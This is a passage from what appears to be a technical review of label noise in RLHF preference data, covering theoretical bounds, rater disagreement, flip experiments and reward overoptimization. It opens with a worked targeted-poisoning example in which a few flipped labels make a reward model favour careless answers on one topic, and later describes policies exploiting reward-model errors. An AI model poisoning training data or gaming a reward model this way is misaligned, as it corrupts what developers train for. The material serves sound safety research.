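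An attacker can produce this kind of error by flipping a few well-chosen labels. Suppose 500 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern one sensitive topic, and raters prefer the careful response in 365 of them (73%). Flipping 116 of those 365 labels, about 0.1% of the dataset, leaves the careful response with 249 wins, so a reward model that recognizes the topic learns to score the careless one slightly higher.

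Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyze corruption of this sort. They add a separate term δ to the reward gap inside the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison. It is zero for an honest label and can take any value up to a fixed limit for a corrupted one. They estimate the rewards and these terms together with a corrected loss function. Up to constants, they prove that the average squared error in the reward gaps is at most

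(s + k) / n,

where s is the number of corrupted labels, k is the number of separate rewards to estimate, and n is the number of comparisons.

While s is no larger than k, corruption does not change the bound's order of magnitude. The bound on the error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows only if s grows more slowly than n, as when corrupted labels go from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If the corrupted share stays at 1%, the bound stops falling at a level proportional to that 1%. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that 1% corruption ruins a reward model. But it doesn't guarantee full recovery at any fixed percentage of corruption, whereas the limit for random flips is 50%.

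The attack on the sensitive topic could succeed even if the average error were small. Reversing those 500 comparisons adds only about 0.005 to the average squared error, because the average also includes the other 99,500. In the theorem, every combination of prompt and response also has its own reward. Bukharin and colleagues remark that the result extends to simple reward functions that generalize between responses, but they do not prove it for the networks that developers train.

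### Raters with different aims

A reward model can also learn an unwanted ranking when no label is wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Omitting the grant helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly, but the labels record only which response each user preferred, not how strongly.

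Another of their examples has three responses and, in effect, three groups of raters. The numbers show how much each group values each response.

| Group | Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate against the other two | | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C. A has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others, but 90% prefer B to C. The Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because B has the best average win rate. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry model gives the same ranking as the Borda count when data is unlimited, raters compare all pairs equally often and the reward function can take any form. If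 raters had compared only A and B, A would have come first, so the order of two responses can depend on which other responses are in the dataset.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the first group claimed to prefer C to B, without misreporting any comparison involving A, B's average win rate would fall to 35%, and the group's favorite, A, would win with 60%.

More data cannot always reveal which response has the higher average value. Suppose everyone values response A at 0, while half the raters value response B at 3 and half at −1. B is better on average, but the labels split evenly. They also split evenly if the values of B are 1 and −3, which makes A better on average. No method that uses only comparisons can distinguish these two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order does match the order of average values if the differences between raters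 amount to independent noise with the same distribution for every response. Information about Pell Grants violates this condition because its value varies much more between users than the value of most other advice.

They also looked for the effect in language models, using HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The original prompts showed which criterion applied, which lets a reward model keep the two aims apart, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The reward model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. This doesn't directly test the Borda result,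 but it shows one set of reasonable labels undoing much of what a reward model learns from another.

### Two sets of bounds and their limits

The arguments so far mostly assume unlimited data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, derive a bound for a finite number of labels. They assume that a frozen language model turns each response into d numbers, called features, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Training only has to find the weights. Labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with no extra flips. If the comparisons vary along every feature, then with probability 1 − η the typical error in the reward gaps, averaged over the training comparisons, is at most

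C × √((d + log(1/η)) / (g²n)), where g = 1 / (2 + exp(M) + exp(−M)).

Here n is the number of comparisons, C is an unspecified constant and M limits how large rewards can be. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the bound. Raising M from 1 to 3 multiplies the labels needed by about 19, because g reflects how little a very lopsided comparison reveals about the difference in reward between the two responses.

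The formula is more useful for these patterns than for its numerical values. The Llama models that Im and Li discuss have 4,096 features. With 100,000 comparisons, M = 1 and C set to 1, the bound is about 1, which is as large as the rewards themselves.

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four responses in which always choosing the highest-scoring one falls short of the best by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons. This happens because scores are unreliable for responses that the data barely covers, and picking the maximum favors the ones that happen to be too high. Scoring each response at the low end of its plausible range fixes the problem in this example. Zhu and colleagues connect the failure to the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

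Developers usually train the whole network, so the features change during training and the reward is no longer a simple weighted sum. For these nonlinear reward functions, Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound with an extra term that does not shrink as data grows, and they leave removing it as an open problem. They also show that the true reward function minimizes the loss under unlimited data, so the extra term may reflect a weakness in the proof rather than in the networks.

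Im and Li include flips explicitly. They model the prompts' internal representations as two clusters of points on a sphere. One answer is right for the first cluster and the opposite answer for the second, as with statements that call for "yes" or "no". They prove their result for training only the last layer, and for stopping while the loss is still close to its starting value. It covers DPO and two similar methods. For flip rates up to

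1/2 − constant × ((2 + κ)/κ) × √(log N / N),

the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most c × exp(−dκ² / (5(2 + κ))). N is the number of training examples, κ measures how tightly the clusters concentrate, and c is another constant. With d = 4,096 and κ = 1, the exponential is practically zero. With d = 512 and κ = 1/8 it is 0.47, so the guarantee is worth little.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(κ²(1 − 2e)²). The dependence on e is the same as in the near-tie calculation, though Im and Li derive it differently. The full theorem is too demanding to apply as printed, because its conditions on the angle between the clusters hold only if log N is above 24, or more than 26 billion examples.

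Im and Li also remark that uneven flip rates should do no harm, with the average rate replacing e. Their proof assumes that label flips are independent of an example's position in its cluster, so it supports the remark only for errors unrelated to the content, not for the bias of raters who favor confident answers. A setting with two clusters and a fixed pair of answers also differs from judging two long essays, where quality depends on many features of both responses.

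Neither analysis deals with memorization. Most comparisons get a single label, and a network with billions of weights can fit individual flipped labels instead of averaging over similar pairs. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the features fixed, and Im and Li avoid it by stopping training early. The 50% limit depends on this averaging, so a large network trained for too long could fail at flip rates well below 50%.

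## Experiments that flip labels and measure reward-model accuracy

Researchers test whether reward models average over wrong labels or memorize them by reversing a known share of the training labels and measuring how well the trained model ranks held-out pairs. Text reward models usually keep more than half of their advantage over guessing when about 30% of labels are reversed at random. Errors that follow a pattern can reduce accuracy far more. In one experiment, reversing 10% of labels according to response length removed 87% of that advantage.

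### Control tasks with a known reward

The cleanest experiments use simulated control tasks, such as teaching a jointed figure to walk. A program computes the true reward at every moment, so a script can replace the human rater. The simplest script adds up the true reward over each of two short clips and always prefers the clip with the higher total. Other scripts declare a tie when the totals are close, or reverse the answer with a fixed probability. Many studies take their scripts from B-Pref, a 2021 robotics benchmark. The researcher knows the flip rate exactly and can score the trained policy with the true reward instead of test labels, which could contain errors.

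Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, used 2,000 scripted comparisons per task to train a simulated four-legged robot to run, walk, stand and jump. With clean labels, the robot averaged 847 points out of a possible 1,000 or so, and the best of five rival methods averaged 631. The score fell gradually as the flip rate rose, but at 20% it was still above the rivals'. Flips affected a two-legged walker less, and its score dropped noticeably only at 20%. As the flip rate on the four-legged robot approached 50%, both the new method and a rival scored lower, and the gap between them narrowed.

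The method may partly explain that tolerance. It has no separate reward model, and it learns general features of the robot's movements before it uses any comparisons. The comparisons are then needed mainly to find a direction in the space of 50 learned features, which should take far fewer labels than training a large network from scratch.

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates errors that depend on features of the behavior, whereas the flips above do not depend on what the clips show. On two standard suites of control tasks, existing algorithms for removing wrong labels had trouble detecting these errors. That is not surprising, since a detector that flags labels that disagree with those of similar pairs will miss an error that all the similar pairs share. The paper also argues that vision-language models, which can judge clips in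 place of people, make errors of this kind.

### How closely scripts match people

A script is a useful substitute for human labellers only if people's labels have similar effects. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had 50 people judge each pair of clips and used the majority's choice. They trained one set of policies on these labels and another on labels from an error-free script, with 1,000 labels per policy. The labels arrived in ten rounds, the last after 190,000 of the 500,000 training steps. A score of 1 in the table means the policy did as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

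| Stage of training | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 190,000 steps | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Script | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Remaining 310,000 steps | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Script | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The crowd's labels and the script's worked about equally well until the last round, after which policies trained on the script's labels performed better. A majority vote of 50 people removes nearly all independent mistakes, so the crowd's remaining errors must be ones that people share, or come from pairs that people can't tell apart. Metcalf and colleagues favor the second explanation. As the policy improves, its clips all look nearly right, but a script can still add up differences in reward that a viewer can't see. The crowd also missed some visible differences. One policy trained on its labels to walk was running, with both feet off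 the ground at once.

The later rounds are hard to interpret because by then the two sets of policies moved differently, so the crowd and the script were judging different clips. But in the first round, both judged the same 173 pairs. After 20,000 further training steps, the crowd's policies scored higher on all three tasks, with 0.66 against 0.54 for standing, 0.87 against 0.69 for walking and 1.01 against 0.96 for running. The scores use the true reward, so policies trained on the crowd's labels earned more of that reward than policies trained on labels computed from it. Perhaps people gave credit for clumsy movements in the right direction, which the reward function barely rewards. In either case, the share of labels that contradict the true reward does not reliably predict how much harm they do.

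This helps explain a finding from Yang and colleagues. In two sets of recordings of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, 60% of the human labels in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the programmed reward. If these were random flips, a reward model would learn to rank clips backward. Yet their method scored 70 and 89 on the two sets, and a rival method, DPPO, scored 76 and 75. Another, LiRE, scored 4.5 and 14 with the same labels, so high scores were not guaranteed.

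These results don't show that training can tolerate 60% random errors. The raters may have judged something other than the programmed reward, such as whether the pen ended up in the right position. The recordings may also contain enough competent behavior that a policy that stays close to them does well regardless of the labels. Researchers call this effect the survival instinct, and Yang and colleagues chose different data for their main tests to avoid it. Training on labels assigned by coin toss would have shown how much the human labels contributed.

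### Flipping 30% of text labels

Text has no programmed reward, so most experiments flip human or AI labels and test on other labels of the same kind. Shen and colleagues did this with four public datasets. HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF cover helpfulness and harmlessness, LMSYS contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback's responses and labels are both AI-generated. They trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table gives each reward model's accuracy with 30% of training labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

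| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that all four datasets are "extremely noise invariant" and that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. Percentages of peak accuracy make the results look better than they are, because guessing already gives 50%. If the peak is 70%, a reward model that has learned nothing still "keeps" 71% of it. A fairer measure is the share of the advantage over chance that survives:

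advantage kept = (accuracy with flips − 50%) / (peak accuracy − 50%).

The table doesn't list the peaks, so the answer depends on what peak one assumes. These are the results for the lowest and highest entries:

| Assumed peak | Accuracy if 78.9% is kept | Advantage kept | Accuracy if 95.4% is kept | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 51% | 9% | 62% | 80% |
| 70% | 55% | 26% | 67% | 84% |
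| 80% | 63% | 44% | 76% | 88% |

Accuracy still looks good in the best case but is close to failure in the worst. If its accuracy peaked at 70%, the Llama 2 reward model on HH-RLHF would have lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance.

Another benefit of this measure is that random errors in the test labels cancel out. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 90%, and a measured 55.2% means a true 60.5%. The advantage over chance shrinks from 40 points to 10.5 in true accuracy and from 20 to 5.2 in measured accuracy, so 26% of it remains in both cases.

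Shen and colleagues don't state whether they flipped test labels as well as training labels, but their results imply that they left the test labels alone. If they had also flipped 30% of the test labels, a reward model with a peak accuracy of 70% would have scored only 58%, or 83% of its peak, even if the training flips had done no harm. Only a model with a peak of 60% or less could have kept 90% of it. Thirteen of the 16 reward models kept more than 90%, and it is unlikely that so many had such low peaks. The test labels still contained whatever errors the datasets started with.

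They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, whose test pairs come from outside the four datasets. Accuracy on its ordinary chat and safety questions changed little until they flipped 40% of the training labels. On the harder chat and reasoning questions, most of the reward models did so poorly even without flips that the comparison is not very informative. As the flip rate rose, no dataset overtook one that had started ahead of it, so added noise would not have changed which dataset a developer should choose.

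### Flips on top of existing errors

The original errors also affect how to read a flip rate of 30%. Suppose a share e of the labels is wrong to begin with, and an experimenter flips a random share p of all labels. A label ends up wrong if it was wrong and the experimenter left it alone, or if it was right and the experimenter flipped it:

final error rate = e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = e + p − 2ep.

For HH-RLHF, agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers implies an initial label error rate e of about 25%. Randomly flipping p = 30% of the labels raises the error rate to 0.25 + 0.30 − 0.15, or 40%. A reward model that tolerates 30% added flips may therefore be tolerating about 40% wrong labels.

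Rearranging the formula gives

1 − 2 × final error rate = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2p).

The effects of the two kinds of error multiply, so adding 30% flips cuts the useful signal to 40% of its previous size, however noisy the dataset was at the start. A clean dataset and one with 25% errors would each need 6.25 times as many labels to regain their original precision on near-ties, but the second already needed four times as many as the clean one before the flips were added. If a dataset starts with an error rate below 50%, random flips at a rate below 50% can't push it above 50%.

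This allows a rough check on whether reward models average over flipped labels as the theory assumes. If they do, flipping 30% of HH-RLHF's labels should be about as harmful as discarding 84% of them. Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF is enough to reach 95% of full accuracy, so the flips should lower accuracy by around 5%. Accuracy actually fell by 7% to 21%. Flips did more damage than the near-tie calculation predicts, perhaps because they are more harmful on clear-cut pairs, or because the networks memorized some of the flipped labels.

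Llama 2 Chat lost only 7%, though it is the same size as plain Llama 2, which lost 21%. The larger loss is therefore hard to attribute to memorization alone, even though a network with 7 billion parameters can memorize more than one with 350 million. Llama 2 Chat's developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, so it may have learned from unflipped versions of the same labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because it also beat plain Llama 2 on SafeRLHF, by 90.7% to 84.9%. On the other two datasets, plain Llama 2 held up about as well as the smaller models. The table has only one figure for each combination and no margins of error, which isn't enough to determine how size affects tolerance to noise.

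### Lower confidence at similar accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't capture a large effect of flipping labels. As Shen and colleagues raised the flip rate, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this shift, because with 30% of labels flipped, even a response that raters always prefer wins only 70% of its recorded comparisons.

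The shift happened sooner for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF already contained more errors, which would leave smaller gaps for the added flips to shrink. But HH-RLHF also has many pairs of very similar responses, and raters would disagree on those even without making mistakes. How fast confidence falls therefore can't be used to distinguish wrong labels from close calls.

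Flipping labels reduced calibration error, a common measure of quality. It is the average difference between the predicted probability and how often the prediction comes true. If a reward model gives a set of responses a 90% chance of winning and 75% of them win, it is off by 15 points. For UltraFeedback, the calibration error on RewardBench fell from 0.183 without added flips to 0.086 with 30%. The original reward model was probably overconfident, and the flips made it more cautious. But a useless reward model that always predicts 50% would have a calibration error of zero on this test, because Shen and colleagues enter each pair twice, once in each order, so exactly half of the entries are wins.

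### Random labels on a seven-point scale

Some datasets record how strongly the rater preferred a response, which changes what a noise percentage means. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 labels that run from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 to +3 (significantly better). Their method learns cutoffs that divide the possible score gaps into seven intervals, one for each level, instead of reducing each label to a winner and a loser. To add noise, they replaced between 25% and 100% of the training labels with a random draw from the seven levels.

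Most of these replacements do not reverse the winner. If the original label favored one response, three of the seven levels still favor it, three favor the other, and one is a tie, so replacing 25% of labels reverses about 11% of winners. The table lists these converted rates with the results on RewardBench and a second benchmark, RM-Bench.

| Labels replaced | Winners reversed | Winners turned into ties | RewardBench accuracy | Advantage kept | RM-Bench accuracy |
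|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 4% | 80.4% | 89% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 7% | 75.7% | 75% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 11% | 72.2% | 65% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 14% | 53.2% | 9% | 45.2% |

When every label is replaced at random, only half the labels are correct, and the reward model's average accuracy is 53.2%, close to chance. That average is raised by a score of 66.8% on reasoning questions; the other three categories average 49%. The model can't have learned to reason from random labels, so its reasoning score must reflect luck or some quirk of the network it started from.

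Afsharrad and colleagues describe performance at 25% replacement as matching the clean baseline. That holds for RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points, which may be chance. In a second test, they moved labels up or down by one level, and the RewardBench score rose from 80.8% with 75% of labels moved to 84.6% with all of them moved. More noise should not raise accuracy that much, so differences of about 3.8 points probably mean little. The drops at 50% and 75% replacement are too large to dismiss this way.

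The second test, "systematic shift noise", is weaker evidence about systematic error than its name suggests. Each label it changes moves up or down at random, with equal probability, so the errors don't lean in one direction. Accuracy barely changed even when every label moved, but moving a label by one level can't reverse a winner. At most, it turns a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference.

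The results for random replacement are more impressive because the training set had only 8,677 comparisons. Replacing half of the labels leaves about a quarter of the information by the near-tie calculation, equivalent to roughly 2,200 clean comparisons. The reward model still kept three quarters of its advantage. Accuracy on the training labels also fell as the noise increased, which would not have happened if the network had memorized them all. Afsharrad and colleagues tested noise only with their own method, so we can't tell whether an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would have done worse.

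Afsharrad and colleagues added no noise to either benchmark or to HelpSteer2's validation labels. They call that validation set clean, but it still contains any errors the human raters made.

### Random flips against length-dependent flips

All of the text experiments so far introduced label errors without regard to content. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared flipping labels at random with flipping them based on response length, so that the labels came to favor shorter responses. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on HH-RLHF and measured accuracy on the test set.

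The experiments used DPO and two variants meant to resist noise. Dr. DPO explicitly allows for unreliable labels, and GAPO, the paper's own method, gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would reverse after a small change to the policy. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs for which the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities favors the chosen response.

| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, length | GAPO, random | GAPO, length |
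|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

With 30% of labels flipped at random, DPO kept 64% of its advantage over chance. Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model kept almost the same share, 65%, on RewardBench with 32% of winners reversed, although the methods, datasets and tests all differ. Length-dependent flips were much more harmful. At a 10% flip rate, DPO kept 13% of its advantage when flips depended on length, compared with 92% when they were random.

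So few flips can have this effect because the original labels are far from unanimous. If raters pick the longer response 55% of the time, reversing 10% of all labels, each from a longer winner to a shorter one, lowers that to 45%. Shorter responses now win more often, and a model that uses length as a cue will apply the new preference to every pair, including those whose labels were not flipped.

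With otherwise perfect labels, reversing 10% of them can reverse at most 20% of pairs, but existing errors raise that limit. If a share e of labels is already wrong on every kind of pair, a kind of pair is reversed once another ½ − e of its labels change from right to wrong. Reversing a share p of all labels can therefore reverse up to

p / (½ − e)

of the pairs. With p = 10% and e = 25%, this is 40%. If DPO ranked 63.3% of the other pairs correctly and only 36.7% of the reversed ones, its overall accuracy would be about 53%, close to the 51.7% that Cho and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, because DPO then did slightly better at 20% and 30% than at 10%, which no account of the damage predicts. The individual DPO figures are probably uncertain by a few points, but its length-dependent results are below the random ones at every flip rate.

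Dr. DPO did well against random flips but worst of all the methods against length-dependent ones. Its accuracy fell below 50% when 20% or more of the labels were flipped by length. A likely reason is that methods designed for noisy labels give less weight to labels that don't fit the overall pattern, so when the wrong labels form that pattern, the correct ones lose weight. GAPO did better, but with 40% of labels flipped it had lost 88% of its advantage and was about as accurate as plain DPO.

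Cho and colleagues almost certainly left the test labels unflipped. If they had flipped 40% of them at random, even a DPO model trained on unflipped labels would have scored only about 53%, but the one trained on flipped labels scored 57%. The length-dependent results also suggest this, because a model that had learned to prefer short responses would have scored well on test labels with the same bias.

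## Experiments that follow the noise through to the trained policy

A reward model that ranks responses only slightly better than chance can still improve a policy if its errors are random. In the most direct test, training helped even when 45% of the labels were wrong. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because optimization steers the policy toward responses the reward model overrates. Accuracy tests can miss these errors because such responses may be rare until the policy learns to write them.

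### Three kinds of noise at rates up to 50%

Gao, Alon and Metzler tested how label noise affects the trained policy on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. For each task, they trained an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, as the gold reward model. A 770-million-parameter T5 wrote eight responses to each prompt. They grouped the responses into four pairs, labelled the pairs with the gold reward model, and corrupted the labels with random flips, Bradley-Terry randomness or random error in the scores. Then they trained the smaller T5 on the noisy pairs with DPO.

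At noise rates below 30%, another 10 points of noise lowered the trained policy's win rate against its starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the policy still beat its starting model on more than half of the prompts in both tasks. At 50%, where the labels are random, it won on fewer than half, so training made the policy worse.

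The amount of data helps explain why the damage appeared only at high noise levels. Four pairs for each of the 93,000 entries in the summarization training set would make about 370,000 comparisons. By the near-tie calculation, these are worth about 60,000 clean comparisons at a flip rate of 30%, 15,000 at 40% and 3,700 at 45%. Losing half of such a large dataset does little harm, but the information that remains shrinks to nothing as the flip rate approaches 50%.

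At the same noise rate, the three kinds of noise were about equally harmful. This is surprising, because Bradley-Terry randomness mostly affects near-ties, where a wrong label matters less. The win rate may not show the difference, since it counts narrow and clear wins the same.

The experiment may understate the harm from noise in practice. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy is never rewarded for finding new ones that a flawed reward model overrates. Gao, Alon and Metzler expect their results to hold for reinforcement learning too, but did not test this.

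### Failed regularization and successful filtering

Gao, Alon and Metzler first tried to limit the damage from noise by increasing the weight that DPO puts on staying close to the starting model and by raising dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. Staying closer to the starting model generally didn't help and sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout did significant harm.

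Filtering worked better. They converted the gap between each pair's gold scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and kept only pairs where the better response's chance of winning met a threshold. A threshold of 80%, which takes a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half of the data but consistently improved policies trained with Bradley-Terry randomness or random score error, because both mainly corrupt close pairs. It did not help policies trained with random flips, which are just as common on clear-cut pairs. A threshold of 99% left too little data and hurt every policy.

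These gains are probably larger than a developer could achieve, because the confidence scores came from the gold reward model. A developer would have to estimate confidence with a model trained on the noisy labels. The result still shows that a smaller, cleaner dataset can beat a larger one when the errors fall mainly on close pairs.

### Optimizing against a reward model with 25% noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) added label noise to the experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which optimizes a policy for high reward-model scores. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then reversed 25% of the labels to match how often human raters disagree. This is a harsh test, because 25% disagreement implies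 that each rater errs only about 15% of the time.

They trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, which reached 60% to 75% accuracy on held-out pairs. They optimized against these models with best-of-N (N up to 12,500) and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Noise made overoptimization more visible. Coste and colleagues used the noisy labels when they reproduced the earlier best-of-N results, because the effect was hard to see without noise at the values of N they could feasibly test. The rule that independent noise can shrink a gain but not reverse it seems not to apply here, because a trained network turns random label flips into fixed errors. It gives the same response the same wrong score every time, and probably gives similar responses similar wrong scores, so optimizing a policy can exploit these errors.

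Some of these errors differ between reward models, which makes them detectable. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same labels, varying only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then compared three ways of combining the models' scores. In the table, all five models give response A a 2, while one gives response B a 7 and the other four give it a 1.

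| Combined score | A | B | Preferred response | Overoptimization in best-of-N with 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.2 | B | Yes |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 | A | No |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −0.7 | A | No |

A single reward model that scores a response far too high can dominate the average, but the two conservative methods ignore or penalize that score. With PPO, the conservative ensembles needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent overoptimization, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's final quality.

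Coste and colleagues report that ensembles raised the final gold score in best-of-N by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. A percentage gain depends on where zero falls on the reward scale, so the win rates are easier to interpret. With noisy labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models beat single reward models on about 58% of prompts. With 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, ensembles won 72% of the time when their scores were averaged and 74% when the score was also penalized for variance.

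With noisy labels, the variance between the ensemble's reward models was much higher from the start. It grew about 2.5 times during PPO when the policy optimized the average score, but only about 20% when the score included a penalty for variance. This shows that without the penalty, the policy moved toward responses that only some of the reward models overrated.

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. When Coste and colleagues asked for the airport nearest Seattle, the policy trained against a single reward model named the right one and then kept repeating that it was a major hub. They concluded that the reward model had learned to favor long answers regardless of content. Random label flips don't favor length, so this bias must have come from the gold labels or from the way a small network generalizes. The cautious ensembles stopped the repetition, but their policies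 placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is less than 20 miles away.

### Why optimization exploits patterns

Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy after scoring many responses to many prompts. If a reward model overrates one answer about airports and another about cloud computing for unrelated reasons, the two errors push the policy in different directions and have little combined effect. If it overrates answers because they are long, the errors push the policy toward longer answers on both prompts and thousands of others.

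Best-of-N makes it possible to calculate the difference. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, relate accuracy to the share of an apparent gain that is real. They assume that a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions. They solve the equations numerically, but the result simplifies to

real share of the apparent gain = cos²(π × (1 − accuracy)).

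The square root of this share is the improvement that best-of-N achieves compared with a perfect reward model, whatever the value of N.

| True accuracy | Real share of the apparent gain | Improvement compared with a perfect reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2% | 16% |
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 75% | 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, any accuracy above 50% improves the policy, even though 98% of the apparent gain is illusory at 55%.

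Now suppose that a reward model ranks all answers perfectly except worthless padding, which it scores above everything else and which makes up one in 1,000 of the policy's answers. About 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. Best-of-2 almost never selects padding, but best-of-1,000 selects it for 63% of prompts and best-of-5,000 for more than 99%. With best-of-5,000, a reward model with 75% accuracy and purely random errors would produce a far better policy.

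Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to pad every answer. If the policy still chose among padded answers as the starting model did, its KL divergence from the starting model would be log 1,000, or about 6.9. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves toward padded answers, but it also limits real improvement.

### How well accuracy predicts policy quality

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and policy quality by training ten reward models with different shares of flipped labels. All ten started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used the same set of roughly 105,000 comparisons. Each took a turn as the gold reward model for the other nine. For each policy optimized against one of those nine, they divided its gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing against the gold reward model directly.

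More accurate reward models usually produced better policies. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality, which is 1 when the two orderings match exactly, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. But reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality. In a separate set of PPO runs, the correlation rose from 0.48 without a KL penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.1. Accuracy seems to predict policy quality better when the policy stays closer to its starting point.

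When the reward model trained without flips served as gold, the gold score hardly fell even under strong best-of-N optimization, as the theory of independent noise predicts. When the reward model trained with 15% flips served as gold, optimizing against nearly any of the others eventually lowered the gold score. Wen and colleagues attribute the fall to something more complex than independent noise. The flips may have given this gold reward model quirks that the others did not share.

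The design also hides some errors, because a bias that a reward model shares with the gold reward model does not count as an error. All ten reward models began as the same network and learned from mostly the same labels, so they probably shared many biases. This may be why random flips caused so little overoptimization here and more in the experiment by Coste and colleagues, whose gold reward model was a different and much larger network.

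Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that the best policies came from reward models with moderate accuracy rather than the highest. They trained T5 models to write long answers to factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the result held for all three.

This is weak evidence that accuracy does harm. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of 70% to 78%, hardly better than the best reward models being tested. Chen and colleagues varied accuracy by training the reward models for different lengths of time, which can change the size and spread of the scores as well as their order. Picking the best result from many runs also favors the middle of the accuracy range, where there are more reward models and so more chances of a good result by luck.

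### Accuracy and reward variance

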